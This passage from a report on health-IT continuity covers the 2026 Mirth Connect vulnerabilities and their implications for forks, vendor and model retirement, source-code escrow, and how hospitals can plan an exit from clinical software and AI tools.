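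The first big test of the forks came in September 2026, when CISA published an advisory on three new vulnerabilities in every version of Mirth Connect up to 4.7.1. The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* lists their severity scores as 7.5, 8.2 and 8.3. The researcher Abhinav Agarwal had found them by using AI agents to examine version 4.5.2, and NextGen had fixed them in version 4.7.2 on 5 August.

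The highest-scoring fault requires a login. A user can enter database commands in a field meant to limit the number of results, and then copy the engine's configuration. Version 4.5.2 stores the passwords for connected systems unencrypted, so the attacker may also get into those databases and mail servers. The other two faults don't need an account. "The attack is just a message", Agarwal said in BankInfoSecurity's *NextGen Mirth Connect Flaws Expose Downstream System Logins*. The message, written in a common text format called XML, makes the engine read a file on its own server and pass on the contents.

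Both forks descend from 4.5.2, so they probably inherited all three faults unless their developers had already changed the code concerned. Neither The HIPAA Journal nor BankInfoSecurity mentions whether the forks have repaired them. NextGen released its repairs only in commercial builds, so the forks' developers can't copy them and have to locate the faults from the public descriptions and write their own fixes. NextGen would also have difficulty borrowing from the forks, because the Mozilla licence would require it to publish any file into which it copied their code. Three groups may therefore each have to write and test their own repairs, whereas one repair could protect everyone before the split.

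| | Commercial Mirth Connect | BridgeLink | Open Integration Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | NextGen | Innovar | Project team under the Eclipse Foundation |
| New code open | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release history | 4.7.2 in August 2026 | 4.5.4 in July 2025 | Two public releases by June 2026 |
| Paid support | NextGen | Innovar | NovaMap and other firms |
| The three faults of 2026 | Fixed in 4.7.2 | Ask Innovar for a written answer | Ask the Eclipse security team |

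A hospital's scanning software may not help much, because CISA's advisory names Mirth Connect and a scanner that matches product names could pass over both forks. Agarwal also told The HIPAA Journal that other companies resell the engine or build it into their own products, so the name Mirth may not appear anywhere on a product that contains it. Staff should search their software inventories for all three names and ask each supplier about the three fault numbers.

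Hospitals that stayed on 4.5.2 are in the worst position. They have no fix from NextGen, and they can't isolate the server because it has to accept messages from other systems. They can limit which systems may connect to it, block connections to unknown addresses and switch off the affected XML functions, but these are temporary measures until they move to a maintained version.

The open licence partly protected Mirth's users. They could keep running the engine without paying, and within weeks two groups had offered to continue it, but the licence didn't cover NextGen's later work. Users of a small clinical AI tool such as Berta may get less protection, because Mirth had thousands of users and several firms that already made a living from it.

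### When a proprietary product ends

When a vendor withdraws a proprietary product, customers normally have no right to continue developing it. A hospital that runs the software on its own server may be able to keep using the last version until the licence expires, but the vendor will no longer fix it. If the vendor hosts the software, the service ends when the vendor chooses.

Model retirement is a smaller version of the same problem. The product survives, but the vendor replaces the model inside it and the hospital has to test the product again. When Alberta's scribe moved from GPT-4o to Claude, for example, doctors still needed to know whether the notes were as good. A hospital that connects Berta to a commercial model can also lose that model or face a higher price for it. Vaid and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that organisations adopting Berta have no exposure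 to vendors' price changes or discontinued services. Their claim is true only of the application itself and of copies that use only local models.

A price rise rarely ends a service immediately, but it can force a hospital to stop using the service if it has no alternative ready. Mirth Connect's licence change meant that free users had to start paying if they wanted new versions. A vendor can raise its price more when switching would be expensive, so a tested substitute can also help the hospital negotiate.

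Babylon Health, a London company, offered patients an AI symptom checker alongside video appointments with doctors. Investors valued it at about $4 billion when it joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021. In August 2023 it shut down its US business, and its American patients had to find care elsewhere. Its UK business went into administration, but eMed bought the operation, and an NHS practice with more than 100,000 patients stayed open. The practice survived largely because the UK business found a buyer, which neither its patients nor the NHS could have counted on.

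Babylon's customers would have needed doctors, staff to maintain the medical content, and running servers as well as the code to continue the service, so an open licence would have provided only part of what they needed. Orthanc's open licence helped its users more when Osimis closed, because they ran the software on their own machines and its founders were still working on it.

### What source-code escrow can and can't do

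A hospital can ask a proprietary vendor for source-code escrow, which gives some of the protection of an open licence. The vendor deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it to the hospital if certain events happen. The contract lists those events, sets how often the vendor must update the deposit, and licenses the hospital to maintain the released code for its own use.

An escrow agreement that covers only insolvency would not help customers if a solvent vendor stopped supporting the tool. The hospital should therefore add the end of support, and a failure to repair serious faults within an agreed time, to the events that trigger release.

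A deposit for an AI tool needs more than the code. For a fracture detector, it would also need the model weights, the code that prepares the images, the exact library versions, the test cases and the build instructions. The training data would help, but the vendor may have no right to share it. If an AI scribe sends its transcripts to OpenAI or Anthropic, the vendor can't deposit the language model because it doesn't have the weights. The hospital would then need its own contract for that model, or a replacement.

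Deposited code also goes out of date. A vendor that updates its product every month but its deposit once a year could leave the hospital with code that is 11 months old. Escrow agents sell checks of the deposit that range from listing the files to building a working copy, and for a tool that matters to patients, only building a working copy is fully convincing. Release can be slow because the vendor or an insolvency administrator may dispute that the event that triggers it has happened.

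Even a perfect escrow deposit gives the hospital a program that none of its staff wrote. Few hospitals could quickly learn, secure and run it, and changing it may make the hospital the manufacturer of a medical device. Escrow makes the most sense for a large group of customers that could hire the vendor's former developers, or for a product that would take years to replace. If a tool costs little to replace, the hospital would probably do better to spend the money on testing a substitute.

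### An exit plan

A hospital should write its exit plan before it starts using a tool, while it can still negotiate the contract and nobody is in a hurry. The plan should set out the conditions under which the hospital would act. The thresholds below are examples, and a hospital should tighten them for tools that affect urgent care.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Maintainers publish nothing and answer nobody for 12 months | Look for a fork or a firm that will maintain the code |
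| A serious fault has no fix after 30 days | Limit or switch off the tool |
| The owner changes the licence or sells the product | Save the last acceptable version with its licence, then compare the options |
| The price rises by more than 25% | Repeat the cost comparison with the substitute |
| A vendor announces the end of a product or model | Set a retirement date |

The next part of the plan is data export. For an imaging tool, the hospital needs the results in standard DICOM, along with the model version that produced each one. For a scribe, it needs the notes and doctors' customised templates, plus any recordings and transcripts it must legally keep. For an integration engine, it needs the channels, their scripts and the message history. Staff should try loading an export into another system once a year, because a file that only the old product can read isn't much use.

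A tool that receives orders and returns results in standard formats is easier to replace, because the systems around it do not need to change. Berta, for example, can use any language model that accepts requests in the same form as OpenAI's service. OIE can run existing Mirth channels, so a hospital's first move from Mirth to a fork should be fairly easy. A second move may be harder, because any channels that staff have rebuilt around BridgeLink's new code-translation tool may not work in OIE. The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a list of the features that only one fork offers and using them only where the benefit is clear.

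Suppose a hospital has 100 channels, and each takes 2 hours to move to a compatible fork and check, but 20 hours to rebuild in an unrelated product. Moving to the fork would take 200 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, while rebuilding would take 2,000 hours, or more than a year. These figures are assumptions, but IntuitionLabs also notes that leaving Mirth for a different kind of engine could mean redeveloping hundreds of interfaces. A hospital with this much to rebuild has to start before the final notice.

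The hospital should test a substitute AI tool by running it on the archived cases from the original comparison and then silently on live ones. For a substitute engine, it can copy a week of messages from one low-risk channel to the new system and compare every output with the old system's, without delivering the copies. It should repeat the test when either the current product or its substitute changes substantially. If no substitute is good enough, the plan should explain how clinicians will work without the tool and how long they could manage.

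The hospital can then plan the old tool's retirement by counting back from the end of support. If support ends on 31 December and the move needs six weeks of work, a month of running both systems and a month in reserve, staff have to start by about 19 September. Some departments will ask to keep the old tool longer. The committee can allow this if it records the reason, names a person who accepts the risk and sets a new retirement date, because software kept temporarily can still be running years later.

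On the day the old tool is retired, staff switch it off, tell its users, and check that nothing still sends it data. They archive the records that the law requires, along with the version and settings that produced past results, and delete model weights if the licence requires it. They also close the tool's accounts and change every password it held for other systems. Changing these passwords is particularly important with Mirth Connect 4.5.2, because anyone who finds an old copy of the server may be able to read them.
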